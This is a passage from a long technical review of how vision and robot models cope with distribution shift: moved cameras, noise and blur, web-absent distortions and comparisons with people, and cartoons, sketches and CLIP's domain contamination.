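Heo and colleagues provide further evidence that the model still has the skill after the camera is moved, and they used no demonstrations from the new viewpoint. They used a separate model to convert the current camera images into the ones the training cameras would have taken, and gave these to an unchanged π0.5. Its average success rate with a moved outside camera rose from 69.9% to 94.5%, and after the largest changes from 45.0% to 92.5%. The method requires the positions of the old and new cameras,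 and for LIBERO the researchers first had to train the image generator on simulated scenes.

Poorly generated images can lower the success rate. On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded 49.0% of the time with the moved camera's original images, 31.7% with those images stretched as if the whole scene were flat, and 88.6% with images from the image generator.

Heo and colleagues also moved the wrist camera, which LIBERO-Plus had left in place. On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded 92.4% of the time with the original views, 40.8% after small changes to the wrist camera and 5.2% after large ones. The wrist camera can therefore protect a robot from changes to the outside camera, but a robot that depends on it is vulnerable when the wrist camera itself moves.

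### Training robots to handle new views

Another approach is to include more viewpoints in the training data. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes, kept the successful runs, and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 of them. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training views differed from the test views by only about 5 degrees, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would handle camera positions far from those in training. The training data did not vary the starting pose, and success with a new one rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

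In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rendered the same moment of a task from the original camera and from a moved one, then penalised the robot policy π0.5 for predicting different movements from the two images. With the wrist camera blacked out, ordinary fine-tuning gave 16.8% success under LIBERO-Plus camera changes. Training on the image pairs raised this to 79.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.2%. When the researchers applied the penalty to images of different moments, success was only 25.8%. The improvement therefore depended on matching views of the same moment, not just on making predictions more alike.

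The conversion between camera and robot coordinates can also be taken out of the model's hands. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, trained a model to predict movements relative to the camera. In their notation, a movement A in robot coordinates becomes

A_camera = T × A_robot × T⁻¹

where T is a matrix that describes the position and direction of the camera. Software reverses the conversion before the arm moves. If someone turns the camera, the model can still predict "move right in the image", and the software works out what this means for the robot. But someone has to measure the camera's new position first. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) avoids this by having the model infer a suitable set of directions from the image. Its success on LIBERO-Plus was 69.7% under camera changes and 98.3% under lighting changes.

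A model can also learn to use the viewpoint as a cue for which task to perform. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right. When they swapped the views, the model never completed the task it was given, and 73% of the time it performed a task from the group it had seen from that side in training.

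The proposed remedy, DILL, first trains two video encoders. One learns to give similar descriptions to the same actions filmed under different conditions, and the other learns to describe the conditions, such as viewpoint and background. The robot model then learns to predict the first encoder's description of what will happen next, while a penalty discourages the robot model from including information about the conditions in its own description of the current image. In the swapped-view test, DILL completed the right task 58% of the time and performed a task from the wrong group 5% of the time.

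On LIBERO-Plus, DILL succeeded 68.4% of the time under camera changes and 69.4% under lighting changes, compared with 81.6% on unchanged tasks. A simpler model trained on the same varied images scored 39.3% under camera changes, so both the training method and the data helped. However, DILL's robustness came with lower success rates on unchanged tasks and under lighting changes than OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, which scored 95.3% and 76.8%.

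### Why scores differ between papers

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes is 59.7% in the main LIBERO-Plus results but 10.4% in the DILL paper. The 10.4% is for the version without a wrist camera, because Kim and colleagues compared DILL only with models that lacked one. It is also lower than the 16.8% in the table above because Fei and colleagues later removed tasks that most models could solve and rebalanced the rest.

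The results for π0.5 vary just as much. Before any remedy, its success rate with a moved camera was 69.9% in Heo and colleagues' tests, 48.5% in Li and colleagues' and 16.8% in Huang and colleagues'. The first two groups selected their own camera positions and kept the wrist camera, while the third used the LIBERO-Plus positions and blacked out the wrist camera. Given this variation, a method with 87% success is not necessarily better than one with 68%. Each method needs to be compared with a baseline that had the same cameras, test positions and training data.

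A model can also score well overall and still do poorly when the camera is moved. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that lost only 1.6 points under lighting changes but fell to 9.8% under camera changes. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% success over all seven LIBERO-Plus changes, 2.1 points better than π0.5. It reached 86.8% under lighting changes but only 60.9% under camera changes, where the best competing model scored 75.8%. Moved cameras remain a problem for some of the newest models, though no longer to the same degree for all of them.

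LIBERO-Plus also leaves the tasks themselves unchanged. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, introduces LIBERO-Gen, which includes tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. The best model, π0.5, succeeded only 64.0% of the time on the spatial version and 21.2% on the task version.

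### Tests on physical robots

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 15 tasks with a real robot arm, then tested them with another camera near the original one. They ran ten trials per task.

| Model | Original camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 63.3% | 42.0% |
| π0 | 50.7% | 34.7% |
| Their model, robot coordinates | 58.0% | 41.3% |
| Their model, camera coordinates | 68.0% | 54.0% |

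The drops are smaller than many in LIBERO-Plus, perhaps because the new camera was close to the old one. Using camera coordinates improved success with both cameras but reduced the drop only from 16.7 to 14.0 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 150 trials per figure.

In Heo and colleagues' physical tests, π0.5 typically moved the gripper close to the object but failed to grasp it or put it down in the right place. This is the kind of error one would expect if the model retained what it had learned about the task but estimated positions incorrectly. Generating images from the old viewpoint restored success to about its original level. Li and colleagues report that their adapted model worked consistently on five physical tasks, but they give no success rates.

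Huang and colleagues' method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4% on three tabletop tasks with cameras in positions that were not in the training data. Kim and colleagues tested DILL with new cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter in the foreground. Under these changes, a standard model's success fell from 84.1% to 64.0%, while DILL's fell from 88.9% to 82.0%. DILL's encoders had not been trained on these changes, so the benefit extended at least somewhat beyond its training conditions.

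## Noisy, blurred and distorted images, with people as the comparison

Noise, blur and similar distortions change an image's pixels but leave every object in place. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that training a model on distorted images works extremely well for the distortion used in training, but can fail almost completely for another that people see as similar.

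### Training on one kind of noise

The researchers first compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or knife. Twelve experiments, most with five or six people, produced 82,880 answers. The networks did about as well as people on greyscale pictures but worse on nearly all other distortions, especially noise, blur and rotation. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle.

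The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on distorted pictures, one network for each distortion. These networks beat people by a wide margin on the distortions they were trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than chance on uniform noise, which makes every pixel brighter or darker by a random amount. A network trained on uniform noise did just as badly on salt-and-pepper noise.

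A solution to one kind of noise may not work for the other. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels all have a true value of 120. Uniform noise changes all of them, so no single pixel is reliable, but the errors mostly cancel and the average is close to 120. Salt-and-pepper noise might turn three of the pixels white (255) and leave the other six alone. The average is then 165, but a network that skips the white pixels can read the exact value from any of the others. Skipping was especially easy in this experiment because the researchers had first lowered the contrast, so every original grey lay between 89 and 166, and any black or white pixel had to be noise. They did not check whether the networks learned to average or to skip, but either rule would do well on the noise used in training and poorly on the other.

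More variety in training did not solve the problem. The researchers trained a single network on eight distortions and left out one of the two kinds of noise. The network became accurate on all eight, but it was only 11 to 14% accurate on the noise left out of its training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The networks had learned to handle particular distortions rather than to ignore distortion in general. Both approaches do equally well in training, because a separate solution for each distortion is enough to get the training pictures right. Nobody can list every distortion a camera might produce, so adding distortions to the training data one at a time will always leave some out.

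### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset for measuring how models cope with distortions they have not trained on. It contains ImageNet's test photographs altered by 15 kinds of digital corruption, each at five levels of severity.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
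| Blur | out of focus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the standard score compares a model's errors with AlexNet's. For each corruption, the model's total error rate over the five levels is divided by AlexNet's total. The final score is the average of the 15 ratios.

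On ordinary photographs, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. On corrupted photographs, its errors averaged 77% of AlexNet's. Several years of progress had therefore reduced errors much less on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that adding the corruptions raised newer models' error rates by about as much as AlexNet's.

The test became the standard one for image corruption. Its makers discouraged training on its 15 corruptions, because a high score would then not show that a model could handle corruptions it hadn't trained on. Researchers who trained only on ImageNet could easily follow that advice.

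### Distortions that the web does not contain

The billions of web images used to train some models include many that are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar pictures. Tests made of drawings have the same problem.

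The researchers responded by inventing six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, slightly bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
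- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with overlapping circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

LAION-C differs more from LAION than ImageNet-C does, scoring about 70 compared with about 40 on a standard measure of the difference between image collections. LAION may still contain pictures like those in LAION-C, but they are probably rare.

The test uses 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and tool. Each photograph appears with each of the six distortions at five strengths, which gives about 131,000 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on them, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000. They also tested 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to choose a class. The students gave 11,400 answers.

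The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision models, and had the two highest overall scores.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 28.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 18.8% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
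| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 20.8% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 19.9% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

In 2018, people were clearly ahead on most distortions. Here the best models match the best people on the first three distortions and far exceed them on the other three, though people still do better than every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" score in the table is the highest among roughly six people for each distortion. This makes the models' lead more impressive.

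The overall averages depend heavily on which distortions the researchers chose. On the first three alone, EVA02-L would average 63% and the best people 64%. The models' lead comes entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that hide parts of the picture.

Part of that lead may come from using the background rather than recognizing the object. Stickers hides about 66% of the object at its weakest and 92% at its strongest, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on the background that is still visible. Many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is also the source of the test photographs, so these models could have learned which backgrounds usually go with which objects there. That shortcut might not work on photographs from elsewhere.

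To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information for classification, the researchers also fine-tuned a large CLIP model on over 336,000 training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. As in 2018, models can therefore learn a specific distortion very well, but the best ones now also do fairly well on distortions they have probably never seen.

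### Whether people are robust because of experience

People have also seen many degraded images, through rain, in dim light or from the corner of an eye. Their robustness might therefore come from a great deal of varied experience, as the large models' robustness does. If so, it should be weak in young children and grow with age.

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. About two thirds of them saw either salt-and-pepper noise, in which up to 35% of the pixels were black or white, or a distortion that warps and smears the picture. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the children then pointed to one of 16 icons.

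Children aged 4 to 6 made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, partly because they did not know some of the objects well. They recognised only 36% of the clear pictures of clocks, while adults recognised 97%. But as the distortion increased, the children's accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as adults' did. They also did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. After about age nine, robustness hardly increased.

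Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen by counting each pause of the eyes as one image. Children aged 4 to 6 make about 2.6 pauses per second, so a five-year-old awake for 12 hours a day has made roughly 200 million. Two of the networks trained on ImageNet had processed a similar number of images, counting repeats, but were 15 to 30% less robust than the children. The most robust network in the study, SWAG, was about as accurate on distorted pictures as children aged 13 to 15, but it had processed 7.2 billion images, while those children had made about 779 million eye pauses.

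These estimates are very rough. Successive views of the same room are nearly identical, so counting every pause probably overstates a child's experience. But children choose where to look and can walk around and touch things, so they may learn more from each image than a network learns from a random web photograph. By one way of counting, a network trained on 14 million different images needed no more data than a child of six or seven with similar robustness. The researchers also selected pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which gave people some advantage over the networks.

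Another paper, *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, cites studies in which children did not recognise objects in noise, clutter or unusual lighting as well as adults until at least age 10. The two findings may be compatible, because one can refer to relative accuracy and the other to absolute accuracy. Suppose noise reduces a child's accuracy from 70% to 49% and an adult's from 95% to 66.5%. Both have kept 70% of their original accuracy, but the adult is still 17.5 percentage points more accurate. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the relative measure is flawed, because someone who guesses on every picture loses no accuracy when the pictures get worse and so appears perfectly robust.

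The results make it unlikely that people become robust to distorted images by gradually gaining experience of them throughout childhood. They do not rule out a large effect of the first four years, since the study included no younger children. Evolution may also have shaped the visual system to cope with rain, darkness and partly hidden objects. But neither early experience nor evolution would amount to practice with salt-and-pepper noise, which few four-year-olds can have seen much of.

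### Whether people and models fail on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still make completely different mistakes. Researchers measure this with error consistency, written κ (kappa), which is based on how often two observers are both right or both wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often a person and a model would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 pictures right. By chance, they would both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they are both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 84%, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. The measure ignores which wrong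 answer each gave.

In the study of children, Huber and colleagues found an average κ of 0.36 between people of different age groups on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, but only 0.13 between people and networks. Young children and adults therefore tended to find the same noisy pictures difficult, while the networks had trouble with different ones.

On LAION-C, κ between people and models mostly fell between 0.15 and 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the models still work very differently from people. They may be right, but the top of this range is as high as the agreement between people in the other study. The two studies used different distortions, so their numbers are not directly comparable, and LAION-C has no figure for agreement between people because each student saw different pictures.

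The difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. EVA-G was right on 67.5% of the images and the average person on 47.0%. Even if EVA-G had been right on every image that the average person got right, κ would be only about 0.60. A low κ can therefore partly reflect the model's higher accuracy. It is better evidence that a person and a model use different strategies when their accuracy is similar.

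### Distorted images in multimodal models

LAION-C tests whether models can name an object, but people also ask multimodal models to read charts, compare objects and solve problems from pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on such questions. The researchers altered the images in 49 ways. Of these, 42 had three strengths and seven were either on or off, making 133 settings.

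The models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, which covers many basic visual skills, nine of the models averaged 88% with the original images and about 47 percentage points less without any image. MMMU-Pro requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning, and removing its images lowered accuracy by only 12 points. MMBench is therefore the better test of how well the models interpret images. The table shows how much accuracy on MMBench fell, averaged over the nine models.

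| Alteration | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| Enlargement, strong | 30.7 |
| Elastic warping, strong | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur, strong | 11.7 |
| Upside down | 10.3 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Glass blur, mild | 8.1 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Glass blur, strong | 5.7 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 |

Strong JPEG compression, by contrast, lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to changes in spatial structure and fairly robust to changes in appearance. They suggest this is because the models process an image as a grid of small patches, and warping disturbs the contents of each patch.

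Some of these drops may have simpler causes. Mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting its colours changes the answer to a question about the colour of a car, but the researchers kept the original answers when scoring. The alteration therefore causes concept shift for such questions, and a model that answers correctly about the altered picture will be marked wrong. The enlargement result is also hard to interpret. Enlarging a picture removes no information, but if the researchers then cropped it to its original size, a sixfold enlargement would leave only 1/36 of the scene. The paper's list of settings gives the enlargement factor but does not mention cropping. The study also did not test people, who might have lost accuracy on strongly warped pictures too.

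Glass blur shows more clearly that the distortion that looks worse isn't always the one that harms a model more. It scrambles fine detail, as a frosted window does, and the mild version did more harm than the strong one. The strong version only adds more smoothing, which might hide some of the scrambled detail. A model that handles a strong distortion therefore may not handle a weaker one.

Larger models were only slightly more robust. On MMBench, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an average drop in accuracy that was 0.4 to 1.4 points smaller, depending on the model family. These trends are based on two or three models per family, and the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, uses only 3 billion at a time. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, probably because they relied more on the images. Removing the images lowered accuracy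 by 7 points for the smallest Qwen model and 17 points for the largest.

More reasoning did not protect the models either. On MMMU-Pro with the original images, the version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0%, while the version that answers directly scored 35.2%. With strongly enlarged images, they scored 26.9% and 26.3%, so the extra reasoning gave almost no benefit.

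## From photographs to cartoons, sketches and paintings

Noise and blur damage a photograph, but most of its colours and surfaces remain. A sketch of a dog may have no colour, shading or fur, and a cartoon may also change the animal's proportions. People cope well with these changes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs. Models trained on photographs did far worse. CLIP models then appeared to solve the problem, but later experiments have cast doubt on that.

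### Four collections of pictures

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, an image dataset whose name stands for photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Researchers usually train a network on three of the styles and test it on the fourth.

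When trained on the other three styles, AlexNet scored 87.7% on photographs, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54.1% on sketches. It had already been trained on photographs from ImageNet, so that style was not really new to it. On average, training on the other styles gave an accuracy 20.2 percentage points lower than training on the tested style itself. The gap was 10.0 points on VLCS, an older benchmark made up of four collections of photographs.

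DomainNet is much larger, with about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six styles. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. They collected photographs, paintings, sketches, clipart and infographics by typing phrases such as "aeroplane painting" into search engines, and 20 people spent about 2,500 hours removing unsuitable results. The sixth style, "quickdraw", consists of 172,500 simple line drawings by players of the online game Quick, Draw!.

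Peng and colleagues trained AlexNet on each style separately. The table compares a network trained on photographs with networks trained on the style in question.

| Style tested | Trained on photographs | Trained on that style | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 72.8% | 72.8% | 0 |
| Paintings | 33.9% | 57.6% | 23.7 |
| Sketches | 23.1% | 56.3% | 33.2 |
| Quick drawings | 4.9% | 68.0% | 63.1 |

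The last column helps to separate domain shift from the difficulty of the pictures themselves. Paintings and sketches are harder than photographs even for a network trained on them, although it also had fewer than half as many training images. Quick drawings are nearly as easy as photographs once a network has trained on them, so they must contain enough information to identify most of the objects, but a network trained on photographs can hardly use it.

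The other two collections are test sets for models trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 images of ImageNet's classes, nearly all of them sketches. ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") has 30,000 pictures of 200 of those classes. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the pictures mainly from Flickr, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's makers had told their workers to choose only photographs, so such pictures are rare in ImageNet's training data.

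ResNet-50 was 92.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes but 36.1% accurate on ImageNet-R. Training first on about ten times as many labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet-R only to 37.2%. A larger network, ResNet-152, reached 41.3%. Training on heavily distorted copies of the photographs gave the best result in the main comparison, 46.8%.

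### Learning from several styles at once

Training only on photographs gives a model no information about which cues are specific to photographs. Domain generalisation methods therefore use labelled data from several source domains and try to learn what stays the same across them, in the hope that it will also stay the same in a new domain.

One family of methods trains a network to compute similar features from images in different domains. DANN adds a second network that predicts an image's domain, such as photograph or cartoon, from these features. The main network learns to classify the objects and to make the second network fail. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the average of each feature and in how the features vary together.

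Matching features brings the domains closer, but it does not ensure that pictures of the same class end up with similar features. Suppose half of the photographs and half of the sketches show dogs, and the rest show horses. If the network gave sketched dogs the features of photographed horses, and sketched horses the features of photographed dogs, the two sets of features would match perfectly, but the classifier would mislabel every sketch. Labels prevent this in the source domains, but it can still happen in an unlabeled target domain.

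Other methods penalise unstable cues. Suppose a model must again tell cows from camels, now with equal numbers of photographs from two regions. Shape indicates the correct animal in 80% of the photographs from each region. The background does so in 95% of those from the first region and 70% of those from the second. Overall, the background is right 82.5% of the time, and in 54% of the cases where the two cues conflict. Ordinary training on the combined data should therefore still favour the background.

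Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. The background does not meet this requirement, because the best classifier should give it far more weight in the first region than in the second. Shape does, so IRM should favour it, even though this lowers training accuracy by 2.5 points. In a third region where the background is right half the time, the shape model would still score 80% and the background model 50%. But if the background had been right 95% of the time in both original regions, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it.

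### A fair comparison with ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of these methods, each with evidence that it beat earlier ones. But they had used different networks and datasets, and had chosen settings such as the learning rate in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) therefore compared 14 methods under the same conditions, including ordinary training, which combines all the source domains and minimises the average error.

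They used seven datasets, including PACS and DomainNet, and left out each domain in turn. For each method and each left-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated the whole study three times. This required training 58,000 models. The table shows some of the results for settings chosen using held-back images from the source domains.

| Method | PACS | DomainNet | Average of seven datasets |
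|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| DANN | 83.6% | 38.3% | 66.1% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 33.9% | 65.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, but CORAL was 1.8 points ahead when they chose settings by leaving out one source domain at a time. They report that none of the improvements was statistically significant. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points, more than any of the special methods.

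These methods can work on problems designed for them. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) notes that most of them beat ordinary training on toy problems such as Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is an unreliable clue to its label. When the researchers used labelled images from the target domain to choose the settings, IRM scored 67.7% on that dataset and ordinary training scored 57.8%. Without those images, the scores were 52.0% and 51.5%. A method that can ignore an unreliable clue is therefore of limited use without a way to find the settings that make it do so.

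Peng and colleagues had already found something similar on DomainNet, in a setting that should be easier because the methods could also use unlabelled pictures in the target style. Four feature-matching methods that learned from five styles averaged between 29.6% and 32.6% accuracy on the sixth, while ordinary training on the same five styles averaged 32.9%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons, when the easiest solution in practice would be to collect and label a few cartoons. Li and colleagues had chosen drawings and paintings because some styles have too few examples to train on. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different styles. Cartoons are easy to find, while a minor artistic movement may have left only a few hundred pictures.

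### Why CLIP seemed to have solved the problem

CLIP models did far better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict, a gain known as effective robustness. Many researchers took this as evidence that CLIP could generalise to new styles.

But CLIP learns from web images, which include many drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed the same problem with an earlier network, which had learned from a billion Instagram images and did better than others on ImageNet-R. They did not count this result as evidence that more data helps with unfamiliar styles, because Instagram also contains renditions.

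One check for memorisation is to remove copies of the test pictures from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) followed an earlier study in which several of the same researchers removed images that closely resembled those in the tests. CLIP still performed well, which suggested that it had not just memorised the answers.

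Removing near-copies still leaves other pictures in the same style. If the test contains a pencil sketch of a lighthouse, the training data may still include thousands of other pencil sketches, some of them of lighthouses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this domain contamination. They estimate that the earlier study's training data still contained at least 11 million renditions.

### Training CLIP without drawings

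To measure the effect of domain contamination, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a large training set with almost no renditions. They started with about 200 million images from LAION, with near-duplicates already removed. That was too many to sort by hand, so they built classifiers to sort them by style.

One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to texture. Images with realistic fine detail counted as natural, even if they were high-quality computer graphics, and images with flat or simplified surfaces counted as renditions. A photograph of a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, for example, counted as ambiguous. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

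The researchers then trained several style classifiers on 13,000 of these images and chose one to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set both so strictly that about 98% of the images selected in a validation test belonged to the intended style. This meant discarding most of the collection, including many usable photographs, and left LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

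The test sets also needed cleaning. In a sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's paintings, 101 were natural images and 104 were ambiguous, so a model could get some of the painting test right just by recognising photographs. Cleaning reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564.

Finally, the researchers trained the same small version of CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows its accuracy on the cleaned tests, averaged over five natural test sets and seven sets of renditions.

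| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. The total number of images stayed the same, so the gain cannot come from more data. Training with the random images gave almost as high an accuracy on renditions, although only about 8 to 14% of those images were clearly renditions. Many others were ambiguous, and some of these probably helped.

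The model trained on natural images scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, about four points more than on the cleaned ones. Photographs mixed in with the drawings had inflated the higher score.

The model had still learned something useful about drawings from natural images. It scored 17.8%, while guessing among the hundreds of classes in most of these tests would give well under 1%. In another experiment, models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding renditions improved accuracy much more efficiently than adding natural images.

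The study is limited in scale. The model was only 39.7% accurate on natural images, while the best recent models score above 80% on ImageNet, and some CLIP models have trained on billions of images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales. They trained models on between 4 and 57 million images, and at every dataset size, those trained only on natural images had roughly 40% of the usual accuracy on most rendition tests. This is good evidence that a few times more photographs would not close the gap, but weaker evidence about a model trained on a hundred times as many.

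The researchers also did not control which objects appeared in each training set. If most web pictures of an object are drawings, removing drawings also removes most examples of that object, so part of the drop could come from unfamiliar objects rather than an unfamiliar style. But accuracy on natural images did not fall, so unfamiliar objects are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

### Whether other styles help with a new one

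Removing all renditions leaves a model with almost no experience of any style but the photographic. A more common situation is that a model knows many styles and then meets another. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*

Researchers trained small CLIP models mainly on captioned ImageNet photographs and added different combinations of DomainNet's styles, keeping the total number of images similar. They then tested the models on 15 classes, such as axe, banana and penguin, in one style at a time. The models had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes.

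| Style tested | Photographs only | Photographs and the other styles | All styles, including the one tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| Clipart | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% |

For sketches and clipart, training on other styles closed a little under half of the gap between the first and last columns. Models tested on sketches gained most from clipart and paintings, and those tested on clipart gained most from sketches. Adding quick drawings or infographics helped little and sometimes slightly hurt performance. Variety therefore seems to help mainly when some of the training styles resemble the new one. Performance on paintings did not improve, perhaps because paintings often contain about as much detail as photographs, so the models had already learned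 from photographs most of what they could learn from the other styles.

Kempf and colleagues also found that including a style for only some classes in training can be worse than leaving it out. They added sketches of DomainNet's other 330 classes to the training data, but still no sketches of the 15 test classes. Accuracy on sketches of the test classes was 28.1%, slightly lower than the 30.1% without any sketches. The researchers suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Every training sketch showed one of the 330 classes, so a model could learn that sketches never show a test class, such as a banana.

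To check this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. This made the shortcut useless, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. A developer who collects a few hundred drawings of some products could run into the same problem when the model has to recognise drawings of the other products.

Quick drawings remained very hard to classify in every version of the experiment that left out the test classes. In one version, a model correctly labelled 50.7% of quick drawings from classes it had seen drawn that way, but only 1.7% from classes it had not. The researchers first suspected that the training captions were the cause, since half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion". Without such captions, the model's final features for quick drawings became more similar to those for other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen classes was only 0.7%.

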